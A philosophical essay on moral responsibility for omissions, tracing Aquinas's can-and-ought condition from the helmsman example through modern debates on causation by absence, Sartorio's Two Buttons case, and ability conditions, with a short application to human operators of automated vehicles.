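# Responsibility for harms caused by inaction: the can-and-ought condition and the operators of automated systems

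## Aquinas's helmsman and the can-and-ought condition

People hold one another responsible for harms they failed to prevent as well as for harms they caused by acting. For example, a parent is held responsible when an unwatched child is hurt, and a nurse when a patient is harmed by a missed dose. This responsibility needs a limit, because for almost any harm, there is someone who might have prevented it. One old proposal is the can-and-ought condition, which holds that an agent is responsible for an outcome of not acting only if the agent could and should have acted.

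A classic statement of the condition comes from the thirteenth-century philosopher and theologian Thomas Aquinas. *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947, I-II, q. 6, a. 3) describes a helmsman who stops steering. The ship sinks, and people attribute the sinking to him. Aquinas says that what follows from a lack of action is attributable to the person who failed to act "only then when the agent can and ought to act". If the helmsman had been unable to steer, or if nobody had entrusted the helm to him, the sinking would not be attributable to him, even if it resulted from his absence.

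### From Aristotle's pilot to a formal condition

Aquinas's example of the ship goes back to Aristotle. In the *Physics* (book II, chapter 3), Aristotle lists the senses of the word "cause" and remarks that one thing can cause contrary results. When a thing's presence produces one result, we sometimes blame its absence for the opposite result, and so "we ascribe the wreck of a ship to the absence of the pilot" whose presence had kept it safe. The Latin text that accompanies Aquinas's commentary on the *Physics* has *absentia gubernatoris* for the pilot's absence and *navis submersionis* for the wreck. Both phrases appear, slightly rearranged, in the *Summa*.

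Aristotle attaches no explicit condition of ability or duty to his remark, but he does require that the pilot's presence was what kept the ship safe. This requirement rules out a passenger asleep in a cabin, who was never keeping the ship safe. It does not rule out a pilot whom mutineers have locked below, because his presence had kept the ship safe until then. Aquinas can accept that the wreck results from this pilot's absence and still deny that it is attributable to him. Under the can-and-ought condition, a harm that results from someone's absence is attributable to that person only if they could and should have acted.

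The condition can be put more exactly. Let A be a person, φ an act and t a time, and let O be an event that follows from A's not doing φ at t. Then:

> O is attributable to A, on account of A's not doing φ, only if (1) A could do φ at t, and (2) A ought to do φ at t.

Requirement (1) is the can clause and requirement (2) the ought clause. In symbols:

$$\text{Attr}(A,O) \rightarrow \text{Can}(A,\varphi,t) \wedge \text{Ought}(A,\varphi,t)$$

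By contraposition, if A either could not do φ or had no duty to do φ, O is not attributable to A. Aquinas's sentence about the exceptions has this form, since he joins them with "or" (*vel*). The locked-up pilot still holds his post but cannot steer, so the can clause fails. An experienced sailor travelling as a passenger could steer, but nobody has given him the helm, so the ought clause fails.

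The formula uses "only if" rather than "if", so meeting both clauses does not by itself establish that someone is to blame. The Latin *solum tunc*, "only then", supports this reading, though Aquinas does not ask whether the two clauses together would be sufficient. The clauses also apply only at a certain time. Aquinas writes that not acting is voluntary *cum tempus fuerit*, when it is time to act. In a later reply on sins of ignorance (I-II, q. 76, a. 2), he holds that a person sins by omission only when the precept binds, so a helmsman who is off watch and asleep is not omitting anything.

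It is less clear what the helmsman must be able to do, since Aquinas writes only "steer the ship". Alejandro Miranda (2021), in *La omisión en Tomás de Aquino y Juan de Santo Tomás*, argues that he must be able to prevent the outcome. If the ship would have gone down anyway, it would make no sense to attribute the sinking to the helmsman merely because he could have moved the rudder. On this reading, the can clause includes a claim about what would have happened had he steered. Miranda infers that Aquinas would have accepted a thesis from recent philosophy, that an omission is never the cause of a result that would have occurred even without the omission.

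In the example, the helmsman meets the ought clause because someone has put him in charge of the helm. *Elements of Moral Theology*, John Elmendorf's paraphrase of Aquinas, strengthens the point by having the pilot desist from his "official duty". That is a fair reading of the example, but Aquinas's general word is *debet*, "ought", and nothing in the article limits it to duties that come with a job.

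### Can anything be voluntary without an act?

Aquinas uses the helmsman as an illustration in an argument about the will. He opens his treatise on human acts by saying that people reach happiness through what they do, and that properly human acts are voluntary. He defines something as voluntary when its source lies within the agent and the agent has some knowledge of the end. He then asks whether anything can be voluntary without an act.

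Aquinas argues that something can be voluntary without any act, because people call voluntary whatever they are masters of, and they are masters of not acting and not willing as much as of acting and willing. He considers three objections. The first is that the voluntary comes from the will, and nothing seems to come from the will except through an act, at least an act of willing. The second is that when the act of willing stops, a person is said not to will, and not willing looks like the opposite of the voluntary. The third is that the voluntary requires knowledge, which itself involves an act.

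Aquinas's solution is that one thing can proceed from another in two ways. It proceeds directly when the other acts, as heating comes from heat, and indirectly when the other does not act, as in the case of the helmsman and the sunken ship. He applies the can-and-ought condition first to the link between the helmsman and the ship, and then to the link between a person's will and that person's failure to will anything. The will can prevent its own not-willing and not-acting, and sometimes it ought to. When it ought to and does not, the not-willing counts as the will's own, as though it had proceeded from it.

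Someone may fail to act by deciding not to, which involves an inner act but no outer one, or there may be no inner act either. Miranda illustrates both cases with a debt. One debtor resolves not to pay and does not pay. Another has negligently forgotten the debt, and it never comes to mind on the day payment is due. Aquinas counts both omissions as voluntary, which is more surprising in the second case.

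Aquinas defends this result in his replies to the objections. He points out that "not to will to read" can mean either willing not to read or merely having no will to read. Only someone who wills not to read is unwilling, so the mere absence of willing does not make anything involuntary. As for knowledge, it is enough that the person had the power to consider the matter. If the person did not consider it when it was time to do so, that omission is itself voluntary.

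Aquinas applies the same condition to ignorance in the eighth article of the same question. Ignorance is voluntary when it concerns what "one can and ought to know", whether passion or habit kept the person from thinking of it or the person never took the trouble to learn it. His contrasting example is an archer who takes proper precautions, cannot know that somebody is coming along the road, and kills a passer-by. The archer's ignorance makes the killing involuntary without qualification. The can-and-ought condition therefore covers what people fail to notice or find out as well as what they fail to do, so it applies much more widely than in the helmsman example.

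### Is duty needed for an omission, or only for blame?

Nobody in this tradition disputes the can clause, but Aquinas treats the ought clause inconsistently. In some places, he counts an omission, or its outcome, as voluntary only if the agent had a duty to act. In others, he requires only that the agent had the power to prevent the outcome.

Aquinas applies the strict version, again using the pilot, in the question on the external causes of sin (I-II, q. 79, a. 1). A person can cause another's sin indirectly by not preventing it, like the watchman in the book of Ezekiel who does not warn the wicked and must answer for their blood. God sometimes withholds help that would prevent sins, so he too might seem to be an indirect cause of sin. Aquinas replies that a pilot does not cause a wreck by not steering "unless he cease to steer while able and bound to steer". God acts according to the order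 of his own wisdom and justice, so the sins are not imputable to him. Since God's ability is not in doubt, the argument depends entirely on the ought clause. Miranda cites another work in which Aquinas applies the same reasoning to the word "omit", saying that God does not omit the goods he could do and does not do, because he is under no obligation to do them.

The looser version appears in the article on whether passion excuses from sin (I-II, q. 77, a. 7), where Aquinas calls a thing indirectly voluntary "if the will could have prevented it, but did not", without mentioning duty. He uses it again when he asks whether Christ was slain by another or by himself (III, q. 47, a. 1). He says that a person is said to drench another by not closing the window through which the rain comes in, and that Christ was in this way a cause of his own death, since he could have prevented it and did not.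 Aquinas needs the death to be voluntary, but he can hardly mean that Christ breached a duty by allowing it.

The two theological cases are in tension. God can prevent a sin but has no duty to, and is not its cause. Christ is the cause of his own death because he can prevent it, although no duty is involved. If the ought clause must be met for an omission to be a cause, the treatment of Christ looks wrong. Otherwise, the defence of God needs some other support.

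Miranda argues that most of the difficulty lies in the word "omission". If the word implies moral failure, an omission requires a duty, but if it does not, there can be voluntary omissions that breach no duty. Such omissions are common in ordinary speech, and Aquinas held that names should follow usage. For example, a person who prefers not to bring up a topic in an interview omits it, whether or not they were obliged to raise it. Miranda concludes that a duty is required for imputing an omission as a fault, but not for its being an omission or being voluntary. He finds further support in Aquinas's metaphysics, where an omission is a privation, the absence of something its subject had the capacity for. A privation of acting therefore presupposes the power to act, but not a duty. Earlier Thomists were divided. In the sixteenth century, Domingo Báñez tied the Latin *omittere* to breach of duty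 and proposed a different verb, *dimittere*, for the innocent cases.

This argument is persuasive about omissions. It is less clear that it settles the helmsman's case, because the passage about him concerns the sinking, which is different from a failure to steer. The seventeenth-century commentator John of St Thomas, born John Poinsot, saw the importance of that difference. In Miranda's reconstruction, he asked the same four questions about omissions that the agent wills for their own sake (staying idle because one wants to be idle) and omissions that are by-products of willing something else (not studying because one has chosen to sleep).

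| Question | Omission the agent wills for itself | Omission that is a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| Can it occur without any act of intellect or will? | No | Not in practice, though its bare concept includes no act |
| Can it be voluntary without a duty to act? | Yes | Yes |
| Can its outcome be voluntary without a duty to act? | Only if the agent intends the outcome | No |
| Can it count as fault without a duty to act? | No | No |

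The third row bears on the ship. John of St Thomas argues that a person's will is enough to produce the person's own not acting, but the outcome needs another cause. The ship sinks in the pilot's absence only if there is a storm, and a man whom a bystander does not help dies only if there is a killer. The pilot's absence cannot physically influence what the storm does. For the outcome to belong to the pilot, something else must connect them, and the only connection John can find is the duty to prevent it, which people treat as a kind of moral influence on the result. He allows an exception for consequences that the omission already contains. Someone who refuses to leave the house misses Mass voluntarily, whether or not there is a duty to attend, because nothing further has to happen.

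Aquinas's allowance for intended outcomes suggests a way to reconcile the two theological cases. He writes that Christ willed his bodily nature to succumb, so Christ's death may be voluntary because he willed it, regardless of any duty. God permits sins but does not will them. It is unclear from the texts whether Aquinas had this reconciliation in mind.

Miranda corrects John of St Thomas on one point. The duties in John's examples all come with an office, as with the policeman who must stop the assault and the pilot who must steer. But a passenger who could save the ship and stays in his seat because he wants it to sink surely does wrong too, even though he has no post to neglect. Miranda explains this by a general duty not to will evil. He adds that a duty to intervene can also arise on the spot for someone who can help and has no proportionately serious reason not to. Aquinas's exception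 for the man without the helm therefore protects him only from answering for the ship as its helmsman, and he may still have other duties.

For blame, at any rate, the dispute changes little. Every party to it requires both power and duty before an omission counts as fault.

### Omissions, outcomes and kinds of responsibility

Modern philosophers have reopened the argument over whether the word "omission" implies a duty to act. Miranda reports that Jonathan Bennett, in 1980, held that a person cannot properly be said to omit something without at least a prima facie duty to do it, meaning a duty that holds unless a weightier one overrides it. Tony Honoré set a slightly weaker condition, that one omits only what the situation for some reason calls for. Michael Zimmerman (1981), in *Taking Some of the Mystery out of Omissions*, observed that omissions look like the clearest examples of not doing,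 "even though no omission is merely a not-doing". Restricting the word in this way makes some sense, since it would be odd to say that a baker in Lyon omitted to steer a ship in the Baltic. But a definition that includes a duty settles by stipulation whether the person ought to have acted, which the ought clause is supposed to decide. It is safer to define an *omission* as a failure to do something, with no fault implied, and to argue about duty separately.

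*Refraining* is narrower. In Myles Brand's 1971 example, a policeman keeps his arm at his side and does not shoot a fleeing youth. He refrains from shooting, which Brand regards as itself a kind of action. A man asleep on a sofa while the telephone rings in the bedroom, by contrast, does nothing about answering it. In Kent Bach's later and fuller analysis, a person refrains from an act when the person has considered it and decided against it, does not do it for that reason, and knows that he or she has both the ability and the opportunity to do it. A helmsman who walks away from the wheel on purpose therefore refrains from steering, but one who drifts into a daydream does not.

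The daydreamer's failure is an *unwitting omission*, one the agent is unaware of throughout. Steven Jensen's *Omissions and Their Causes* (2013) traces how Aquinas revised his account of what causes omissions. Jensen discusses a reader so absorbed in a book that the hour of Mass passes without the reader making any choice about Mass. Such cases are very common, and they are hard for any theory that locates responsibility in choices.

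An *outcome* is the event that follows from an omission. When a helmsman stops steering and the ship sinks, the omission is his failure to steer and the outcome is the sinking. If he abandons the wheel on a calm night and finds the ship unharmed in the morning, he has neglected his duty, but there is no wreck to attribute to him. He may instead stay away out of malice, believing he could save the ship, when in fact nothing could have saved it. Miranda holds that he is then morally at fault for the omission but not legally responsible for the sinking.

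"Responsible" also has several senses, which the helmsman can illustrate. He has *role responsibility* for the ship from the moment he takes the watch, because steering it is his job whether or not anything goes wrong. He has *causal responsibility* if he helped cause the sinking, though storms and rotten planks can be causally responsible too, and it is disputed whether not steering can be a cause. He has *moral responsibility* for a harm if he is open to blame for it, and *legal responsibility* if he is liable under the law to punishment or to paying compensation. Having one kind of responsibility does not guarantee having another. Miranda gives the case of a spectator who watches a beating, has no duty to step in, and holds back because he hopes the victim will die. The spectator is morally at fault for his bad will, but the law does not judge purely inner acts. The can-and-ought condition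 is a test of blame, so it concerns moral responsibility. Role responsibility is relevant to the ought clause because it is one common source of the duty to act.

Many modern jobs resemble the helmsman's, and some of them involve supervising machines. An operator is the person who watches over an automated system in use and whose task is to intervene when it fails. In a driverless car on a test run, for instance, the operator sits behind the wheel while the software drives. The deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, has entrusted the watch to that person, much as a shipowner entrusts the helm. For most of a shift, the operator is right to do nothing. If the car hits somebody while the software is driving, the software plays the part of the storm that sinks the ship in John of St Thomas's version of the shipwreck, and the operator's part in the harm is a failure to brake.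 Blaming the operator for the collision requires showing that the operator could have prevented it and had a duty to. A job description can do much to establish the duty, but it does not establish the ability. An operator who had no real chance of stopping the car is in the position of the helmsman who could not steer.

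## Whether not acting can cause a harm

John of St Thomas thought that only a duty could connect an absent pilot with the wreck of his ship. Many modern philosophers think it more natural to say that the pilot caused the wreck by not steering. The disagreement matters for responsibility because people usually stop blaming someone for a harm once they learn that the person did not cause it. If not acting never causes anything, it is hard to see how staying idle could make anyone responsible for a harm.

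### The gardener and the Queen of England

Suppose that a gardener has agreed to water a plant, does not water it, and the plant dies. Had the gardener watered it, it would have lived. This comparison with what would have happened is the counterfactual test. Where A is a person, φ an act and E a harm:

> A's not doing φ caused E if and only if A did not do φ, E occurred, and E would not have occurred if A had done φ.

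*The Metaphysics of Omissions*, Bernstein's survey of the field, contrasts the counterfactual test with theories that define causation as a transfer of energy, as when one domino knocks over another. The idle gardener transfers no energy to the plant and so causes nothing on those theories, but the counterfactual test doesn't require such a transfer.

The test is too easy to pass. If the Queen of England had watered the plant, it would also have lived, and the same is true of everyone else who could have watered it. The problem extends beyond people. Beebee (2004) describes a geranium that survives a London winter because there is no frost. It would have died if a geranium-eating koala had turned up, so the absence of the koala also passes the test. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, use the term "selection problem" for the difficulty of explaining why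 people pick out one omission from the many that pass the test.

McGrath (2002), in *Causation in Metaphysics and Moral Theory*, presents the problem as a dilemma. Barry promised to water Alice's plant but did not, and the plant died. Carlos, who lives in Australia and has never heard of Alice, did not water it either. The obvious difference between them is Barry's promise, but a promise does not seem able to affect what causes what. So either both omissions caused the plant's death or neither did, and both answers conflict with common sense.

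### Accepting all the causes

David Lewis and Jonathan Bennett were willing to accept that Carlos's omission caused the harm as much as Barry's did. On their view, people leave Carlos's omission out of the explanation because mentioning it would be irrelevant or misleading.

McGrath objects that this explains why Alice does not mention Carlos, but not why she would deny that he caused the plant's death. If someone asked her, she would say that he did not cause it, and she would believe it. If she had merely overlooked something, telling her that the plant would have lived if Carlos had watered it should change her mind. Instead, it would make her doubt the test. Beebee concedes that some people might agree, when asked, that the other neighbours' failures were causes too. But she doubts that they would say the same about a cow's failure to wander in and flick water onto the plant with its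 tail.

A more radical view is that context determines which causal claims are true, as well as which ones are worth making. Whittle (2017), in *Responsibility in Context*, defends this view, known as causal contextualism, with the example of a patient who needs at least 100 mg of a drug to survive and receives exactly 100 mg. The dose caused the patient's survival if the alternative was no drug, but not if the alternative was 200 mg, since the patient would have survived on that too. Similarly, the Queen's failure to water the plant might count as a cause only in an unusual conversation where her watering it was treated as a real possibility. The view fits ordinary speech well, but it implies that two people with different alternatives in mind could give opposite answers about whether the helmsman caused the wreck and both be right. Anyone who bases blame on causation would then have to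 say whose alternatives count.

### Denying that omissions are causes

Beebee takes the other side of the dilemma. She thinks of causation as a network of events linked by causal relations. A failure to water a plant is the absence of an event, so on her view it is not part of the network and causes nothing.

She still thinks omissions can help explain events. Her example is Flora, who usually waters her neighbour's orchids, stops, and lets them die. In her view, the orchids died *because* of Flora's failure to water them, even though that failure did not cause their death. "Because" introduces an explanation, and an explanation can give information about how an event came about without naming one of its causes. "Kennedy died because somebody shot him" is a good explanation, although there was no separate event of somebody-or-other's shooting him. In Flora's case, the information is that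 if she had watered the orchids, their roots would have taken up the water and kept the cells alive.

By this standard, the orchids also died because the Queen did not water them. Beebee accepts this and says that the two explanations are equally true but not equally adequate. The one about the Queen would badly mislead someone who wants to know whom to blame. On her view, people mistake this unhelpful explanation for a false one. McGrath's objection to Lewis and Bennett therefore applies to Beebee too, since she also has to explain people's firm denial as a confusion about what is worth saying.

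The most serious objection to her view comes from Jonathan Schaffer, who argues that many ordinary causes work through absences. When a bullet pierces a heart, the brain stops receiving oxygen, and the lack of oxygen kills. If absences cause nothing, then shooting someone through the heart does not cause their death. Schaffer makes the same point about beheading against Michael Moore, a legal philosopher who also denies that absences are causes. Moore replies in *Four Friendly Critics* (2012) that beheadings do cause deaths, although some other acts that work by removing a safeguard do not. The difference depends on how close the resulting state is to the harm, but Moore has no precise account of closeness.

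Phil Dowe avoids some of this trouble by calling the link between an omission and its outcome "quasi-causation" and allowing responsibility to rest on either causation or quasi-causation. His denial that omissions are causes then makes little difference to who is responsible for what. *Error Theories of Absence Causation Are Not (Yet) Adequately Motivated* questions the reasons for denying that omissions are causes, and rejects arguments that appeal to a simpler account of what exists or to the completeness of physics.

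### Letting norms select the causes

McGrath solves the problem by accepting that Barry's promise makes a causal difference. She rejects the simplest version of this view, on which an omission causes a harm only if the agent morally ought to have prevented it. Kathy arrives late because her alarm clock did not ring, and an alarm clock has no moral duty to ring. People can also cause things by omissions that breach no duty. A hit man's failure to shoot Mr Big is a cause of Mr Big's boarding his plane, though the hit man had no duty to shoot him.

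She therefore replaces duty with a broader idea of what is *normal*, meaning what is supposed to happen. Clocks are supposed to ring at the set time, hearts are supposed to pump blood, and people are supposed to keep their promises. An omission then causes an event if the missing act would have prevented the event and if, had something prevented it, it would have been normal for that act to do so. (She adds a clause for effects further along the chain, such as the death of a bug that feeds on the plant.) This definition covers the alarm clock, which is a counterexample to the version about moral duty.

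Beebee argues that such accounts may describe how people talk but can't be right about causation itself, because they make causal facts depend on human norms, which vary. Suppose Flora often does favours for her neighbours but always gives up after a month. It is unclear whether it is abnormal for her to stop watering on day thirty-one, so it would be equally unclear whether she caused the orchids' death. McGrath handles conflicting standards by requiring only that an omission depart from one standard actually in force. But there are a great many standards, and the more of them count, the closer her view comes to the excess of causes it was meant to prevent.

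Beebee points out that replacing norms with likelihood, so that an omitted act counts only if it might easily have happened, has an absurd result. Under that test, someone who neglects a dog so consistently that there was never any prospect of a visit to the vet would not cause the dog's blindness by neglecting it.

Aquinas takes a position between these views. In an early treatise, *On the Principles of Nature*, he allows that a privation, such as an omission, can be called a cause, but only accidentally. He gives the example of a doctor who builds a house, but does so as a builder and not as a doctor. A lack can likewise accompany what produces an effect without helping to produce it. In the case of the ship, this would mean that the storm sinks it and the pilot's absence is a cause only in a derivative sense, which is close to Dowe's view.

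### Two Buttons

The dispute would matter less if people could be responsible for harms they did not cause. Sartorio (2004) argues in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* that they can, even if omissions are sometimes causes. She supports this by comparing two accidents at a chemical plant.

In *Two Buttons*, a chemical is leaking and will explode unless two workers in separate rooms press buttons A and B at the same moment. Call the workers Anna and Ben. Both know what they are supposed to do, and they have no time to contact each other. Each decides to go on reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. In *Two Buttons-One Stuck*, Anna again ignores button A, but there is nobody in the other room. An automatic mechanism should press B, and it jams. With Anna in the place of Sartorio's "I", the argument runs:

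1. Anna is responsible for the explosion in Two Buttons.
2. Her failure to press A did not cause the explosion in Two Buttons-One Stuck.
3. If it did not cause the explosion in Two Buttons-One Stuck, it did not cause it in Two Buttons.
4. So her failure to press A did not cause the explosion in Two Buttons (from 2 and 3).
5. Nothing else that she did or failed to do caused it.
6. So someone can be responsible for an outcome without having caused it (from 1, 4 and 5).

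To support premise 1, Sartorio argues that Anna and Ben share responsibility for the explosion, as the members of a gang share it for a robbery. If Anna could escape responsibility because B was not going to be pressed anyway, Ben could escape it because A was not going to be pressed. Sartorio finds it unacceptable that each person's wrong would then excuse the other, when the explosion happened only because both of them behaved badly.

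Premise 2 relies on the fact that pressing A alone would have achieved nothing. Someone could reply that Anna's failure was still a cause, because pressing A would have worked if B had not been stuck. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who leaves an inoperable tumour alone causes the patient's death, because operating would have worked if the tumour had been operable. Sartorio argues that this reasoning would eventually make every omission a cause of everything that follows it. Her failure to carry an umbrella in Wisconsin would be a cause of a plant's death in Argentina, because if she had carried one, somebody might have been disposed to fly there and water the plant. This is worse than the problem of the Queen, because the Queen's omission is at least a failure to water the plant.

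The support for premise 3 is that what Anna's failure causes should not depend on whether a person or a machine is in the other room. If two rocks hit a window together and one is Anna's, nobody needs to know whether a person or a catapult threw the other to decide whether hers broke the glass. Standard theories of causation also treat the two accidents alike. On a simple counterfactual theory, Anna's failure is a cause in neither, because the explosion would have happened anyway. On a simple regularity theory, which counts something as a cause if it was sufficient for the effect in the circumstances, her failure is a cause in both.

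The regularity theory supports premise 3 but contradicts premise 2, so its defenders can reject the argument by saying that Anna caused both explosions. They then need some way to avoid the conclusion that the umbrella caused the plant's death. Sartorio regards premise 5 as evident and does not argue for it.

### Responsibility for a joint failure

If neither worker's failure caused the explosion, something about the buttons still must have. Sartorio's answer is the workers' failure to press both buttons together. Writing F(A) for Anna's failure, F(B) for Ben's and F(A ∧ B) for the joint one:

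$$F(A \wedge B) \leftrightarrow F(A) \vee F(B)$$

The joint failure occurs if at least one worker fails to press. Given the leak, the explosion happens in exactly those circumstances, which is a good reason to call the joint failure its cause. Sartorio compares it to someone who sits still at the end of a concert and offends the person in the next seat by failing to clap. Failing to clap is failing to move both hands together, so moving only one hand would have offended just as much.

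F(A ∧ B) causes the explosion even though F(A), which guarantees F(A ∧ B), does not. This may seem strange, but the same thing can happen in other cases. For example, a girl cries on learning that her grandfather is mortal, without knowing that he has just died. His death entails that he was mortal, but his death did not make her cry.

Sartorio then weakens the requirement that people cause what they are responsible for. If an agent is responsible for an outcome, it is because the agent is responsible for something that caused it. That cause may be the agent's own act or omission, or something the agent shares with others. Anna and Ben are each responsible for their joint failure, which caused the explosion, so each is responsible for the explosion.

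When the mechanism jams, Sartorio thinks that Anna is not responsible for the buttons' not being pressed together. Anna is to blame for not trying, but the jam excuses her from responsibility for the explosion, much as unseen sharks would excuse a bystander from responsibility for a drowning but not from blame for ignoring it. This is *moral luck*, in which circumstances outside a person's control affect what the person is responsible for. A colleague's laziness is also outside Anna's control, but Sartorio denies that it excuses her, because the disaster then depends entirely on people behaving badly, and at least one of them must be responsible for it. Sartorio admits that she cannot say precisely why a mechanical failure excuses. She notes that Derek Parfit seems to have thought that the difference between a person and a mechanism could not matter morally in this way.

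### A negligent maintainer

We can test her verdict by supposing that button B stuck because a maintainer skipped last month's service. On the day of the leak, Anna still has the same button, duty and magazine, and pressing A would still be useless. But the explosion now depends on bad behaviour by both Anna and the maintainer, and it would not have happened if both had done their jobs. If a colleague's wrongdoing in the next room cannot cancel Anna's responsibility, it is hard to see how a maintainer's wrongdoing a month earlier could.

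Suppose instead that Ben is at his post, reaches for the button and faints. A human being has failed to press it, but he has done nothing wrong, so the argument about two wrongs cancelling each other does not apply.

| Why B stays up | Would pressing A have helped? | Did anyone besides Anna do wrong? | Is Anna responsible for the explosion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben keeps reading | No | Yes | Yes, according to Sartorio |
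| The mechanism has an undetectable flaw | No | No | No, if her verdict on a purely mechanical jam holds |
| A maintainer skipped the service | No | Yes | Yes, if her argument for premise 1 holds |
| Ben faints | No | No | No, on the same reasoning |

The important distinction therefore seems to be between wrongful and innocent failures, rather than between human and mechanical ones. Sartorio could accept this, since in her example the jam that excuses Anna is purely mechanical. But it makes her view less appealing, because whether Anna is responsible for the explosion now depends on a service record she has never seen. Since people design, install and inspect safety equipment, few jams may be innocent.

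Anyone who finds this implausible could treat all four cases alike, holding Anna responsible for the explosion either in all of them or in none. Sartorio points out that someone who rejects moral luck could hold Anna responsible in both of the original cases. That would not undermine Sartorio's argument against the causal requirement, because premise 1 concerns only Two Buttons.

### Replies to Sartorio

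Moore takes the second option, holding that when each of two omissions is enough to let a harm happen, neither person is responsible for the harm. He describes his exchange with Sartorio as a trade of intuitions about cases, which seems accurate. His view is simple and keeps responsibility in line with the counterfactual test, but it lets each of two lazy workers escape responsibility because the other also failed to act. Legal theorists also disagree on the causal question. Richard Wright has long argued that one of two such omissions can pre-empt the other and be the real cause, though Moore reports that most of his colleagues find this unintelligible.

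Whittle finds it unsatisfying to say, without explaining why, that a mechanical failure "somehow" excuses a person, and she doubts that the distinction between agents and mechanisms is the right one. In her example, a bystander lets someone drown when an old, well-fed shark might have prevented a rescue but probably would not have. The bystander is still responsible for the drowning, although the obstacle is natural. This example is weaker than her objection about the missing explanation, because the rescue would probably have succeeded, whereas pressing A was certain to fail. Whittle prefers to keep the rule that people are responsible only for their acts and omissions and what these cause. She argues that contextualism about causation can then explain the intuitions about both buttons.

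Graham (2018), in *Sartorio on Omissions and Responsibility for Outcomes*, challenges Sartorio's verdict on a different case, from her later work. A witness to a robbery is too frightened and lazy to call the police. Unknown to the witness, the robber's accomplice would have cut the line if the witness had picked up the phone. Sartorio treats the case as if the line were already dead, so the witness is responsible for not trying to call but not for failing to call. Graham thinks she should withdraw this verdict. The verdict also fits poorly with Two Buttons, because here another wrongdoer does excuse the witness. Sartorio might reply that Ben actually fails to press his button, while the accomplice never has to touch the line. In a 2018 reply to Randolph Clarke, she still held that the witness's omission is not a cause in this case.

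Graham also suggests a more drastic solution. The victim of the robbery could fairly resent a lazy witness just as much whether or not the line was working. If being responsible for something means deserving resentment for it, then whether the line worked makes no difference to the witness's responsibility, and people may be responsible only for what they try or fail to try to do, never for outcomes. Premise 1 would then be false, but so would the ordinary judgement that the wreck is attributable to the helmsman who walked away. Swenson's *Causation and Responsibility for Omissions* (2025) defends a less sweeping view, that responsibility always requires alternative possibilities. This view also appears to imply that Anna is not responsible for the explosion, since she could not have prevented it.

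### What the can-and-ought condition needs from causation

Aquinas's condition applies to what "follows from" a failure to act, so it presupposes some connection between the failure and the harm. It is enough that the ship sank *because* nobody steered it, meaning that steering would have saved it. The connection need not be a transfer of energy, or even causation in Beebee's sense. On Miranda's reading, the can clause already includes this connection. The ought clause then excludes the Queen of England, who could perhaps have watered the plant but had no duty to. Together, the clauses rule out many of the omissions that McGrath rules out through her account of causation, without making causation itself depend on norms.

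The condition can therefore survive if omissions are not causes, but its defenders would have to give up the principle that people are responsible only for what they cause. Sartorio's weaker principle would not help them, because if no absence is a cause, the workers' joint failure did not cause the explosion either. They would need to say, with Dowe, that something short of causation is enough for responsibility, or that responsibility for an omission extends to the harms the omission explains.

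If McGrath is right instead, the ought clause is still needed, because her standards are broader than duties. She describes a man who hikes into a forest every week to water a wild plant, forgets once, and so causes its death. He owed the plant nothing, so under the can-and-ought condition its death is not attributable to him as a fault. Her view also makes it risky to argue from causation to duty. If we call someone's inaction the cause of a harm partly because we think the person was supposed to act, we cannot use that causal claim as independent evidence that the person was supposed to act.

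Two Buttons is a bigger problem for the condition than any of these theories. If the can clause requires the ability to prevent the outcome, neither Anna nor Ben meets it, and the explosion is attributable to neither. If it requires only the ability to do one's own part, Anna meets it in Two Buttons but also when the mechanism jams, so the clause does not excuse her there. Neither reading gives both of Sartorio's verdicts. A defender of the condition could side with Moore, or could apply the condition to people jointly, since Anna and Ben could have prevented the explosion together and each had a duty to do a part. On that version, Anna and the negligent maintainer are also jointly answerable, but Anna and a button with an undetectable flaw are not, because a button cannot have duties.

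## What "can" requires

Anna, the worker in Two Buttons, could press her own button but could not prevent the explosion, so whether she "could have acted" depends on which act we mean. Aquinas wrote only that the helmsman must be able to steer the ship. That might mean knowing how to steer, being able to reach the wheel, or being able to keep the ship from sinking. A helmsman can have some of these abilities without the others.

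### Skill, opportunity and timing

Suppose the tennis player Rafael Nadal spent all of yesterday ill in bed. *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP* (Storrs-Fox, 2025) uses this example to separate two senses of "able". Nadal still had the *general ability* to serve faster than 110 miles per hour, since he had not lost his skill. He lacked the *specific ability*, because he could not have served at all that day. Specific ability requires both the skill and an *opportunity*, which means circumstances that allow the person to use it. Blame depends on specific ability, so the pilot whom mutineers have locked below has an excuse, because he has no opportunity to use his skill. A passenger who finds the wheel unattended also has an excuse if he lacks the skill to steer.

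The phrase "could have" is ambiguous in another way. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, gives the example "You could have ended my career". It might mean that a careless remark came close to ending the career, or that the person had the power to end it and held back. The can clause concerns power, so it is not enough that the ship might have stayed afloat.

The formula for the can-and-ought condition requires that the agent could act at time t. Taken literally, this is too strict. In one of Storrs-Fox's examples, a man jumps into a pit at 8:55 to avoid helping someone at 9:00. He is unable to help at 9:00, but that doesn't excuse him. In another, Laura punches Al. Ten milliseconds before her fist lands, she can no longer stop it, but she is still to blame. The clause should therefore count abilities the person had at or shortly before the time of action. It can't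 count every earlier ability, though. A driver who hits a pedestrian could have avoided the accident by taking a different route, but had no way of foreseeing that the route mattered. Storrs-Fox suggests that an earlier time is relevant only if the person could then reasonably have foreseen where the choice might lead.

### Sharks and Sloth

In 1978, van Inwagen proposed the Principle of Possible Action, which says that nobody is responsible for omitting an act they could not have performed. It has the can clause but not the ought clause. *Reply to van Inwagen* discusses a companion principle, which says that people are responsible for a fact only if they could at some time have acted so that it would not have been a fact. In the helmsman's case, the first principle applies to the failure to steer and the second to the sinking.

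The best-known support for the principle is a case that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call *Sharks*. John sees from the beach that a child out at sea is in trouble. He thinks he could rescue the child but decides not to bother, and the child drowns. John does not know that there are sharks in the water that would have eaten him if he had swum out. Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, agrees with Fischer and Ravizza that John is not responsible for failing to save the child, because he could not have saved the child. John may well be responsible for deciding not to bother and for not trying.

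The same seems to be true of omissions that deserve credit. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, imagines a thug who decides against robbing an elderly driver with a flat tyre. The thug does not know that five Mafia gunmen are guarding drugs in the boot and would have shot him if he had tried. He can take some credit for not trying to rob the driver, but none for not robbing him.

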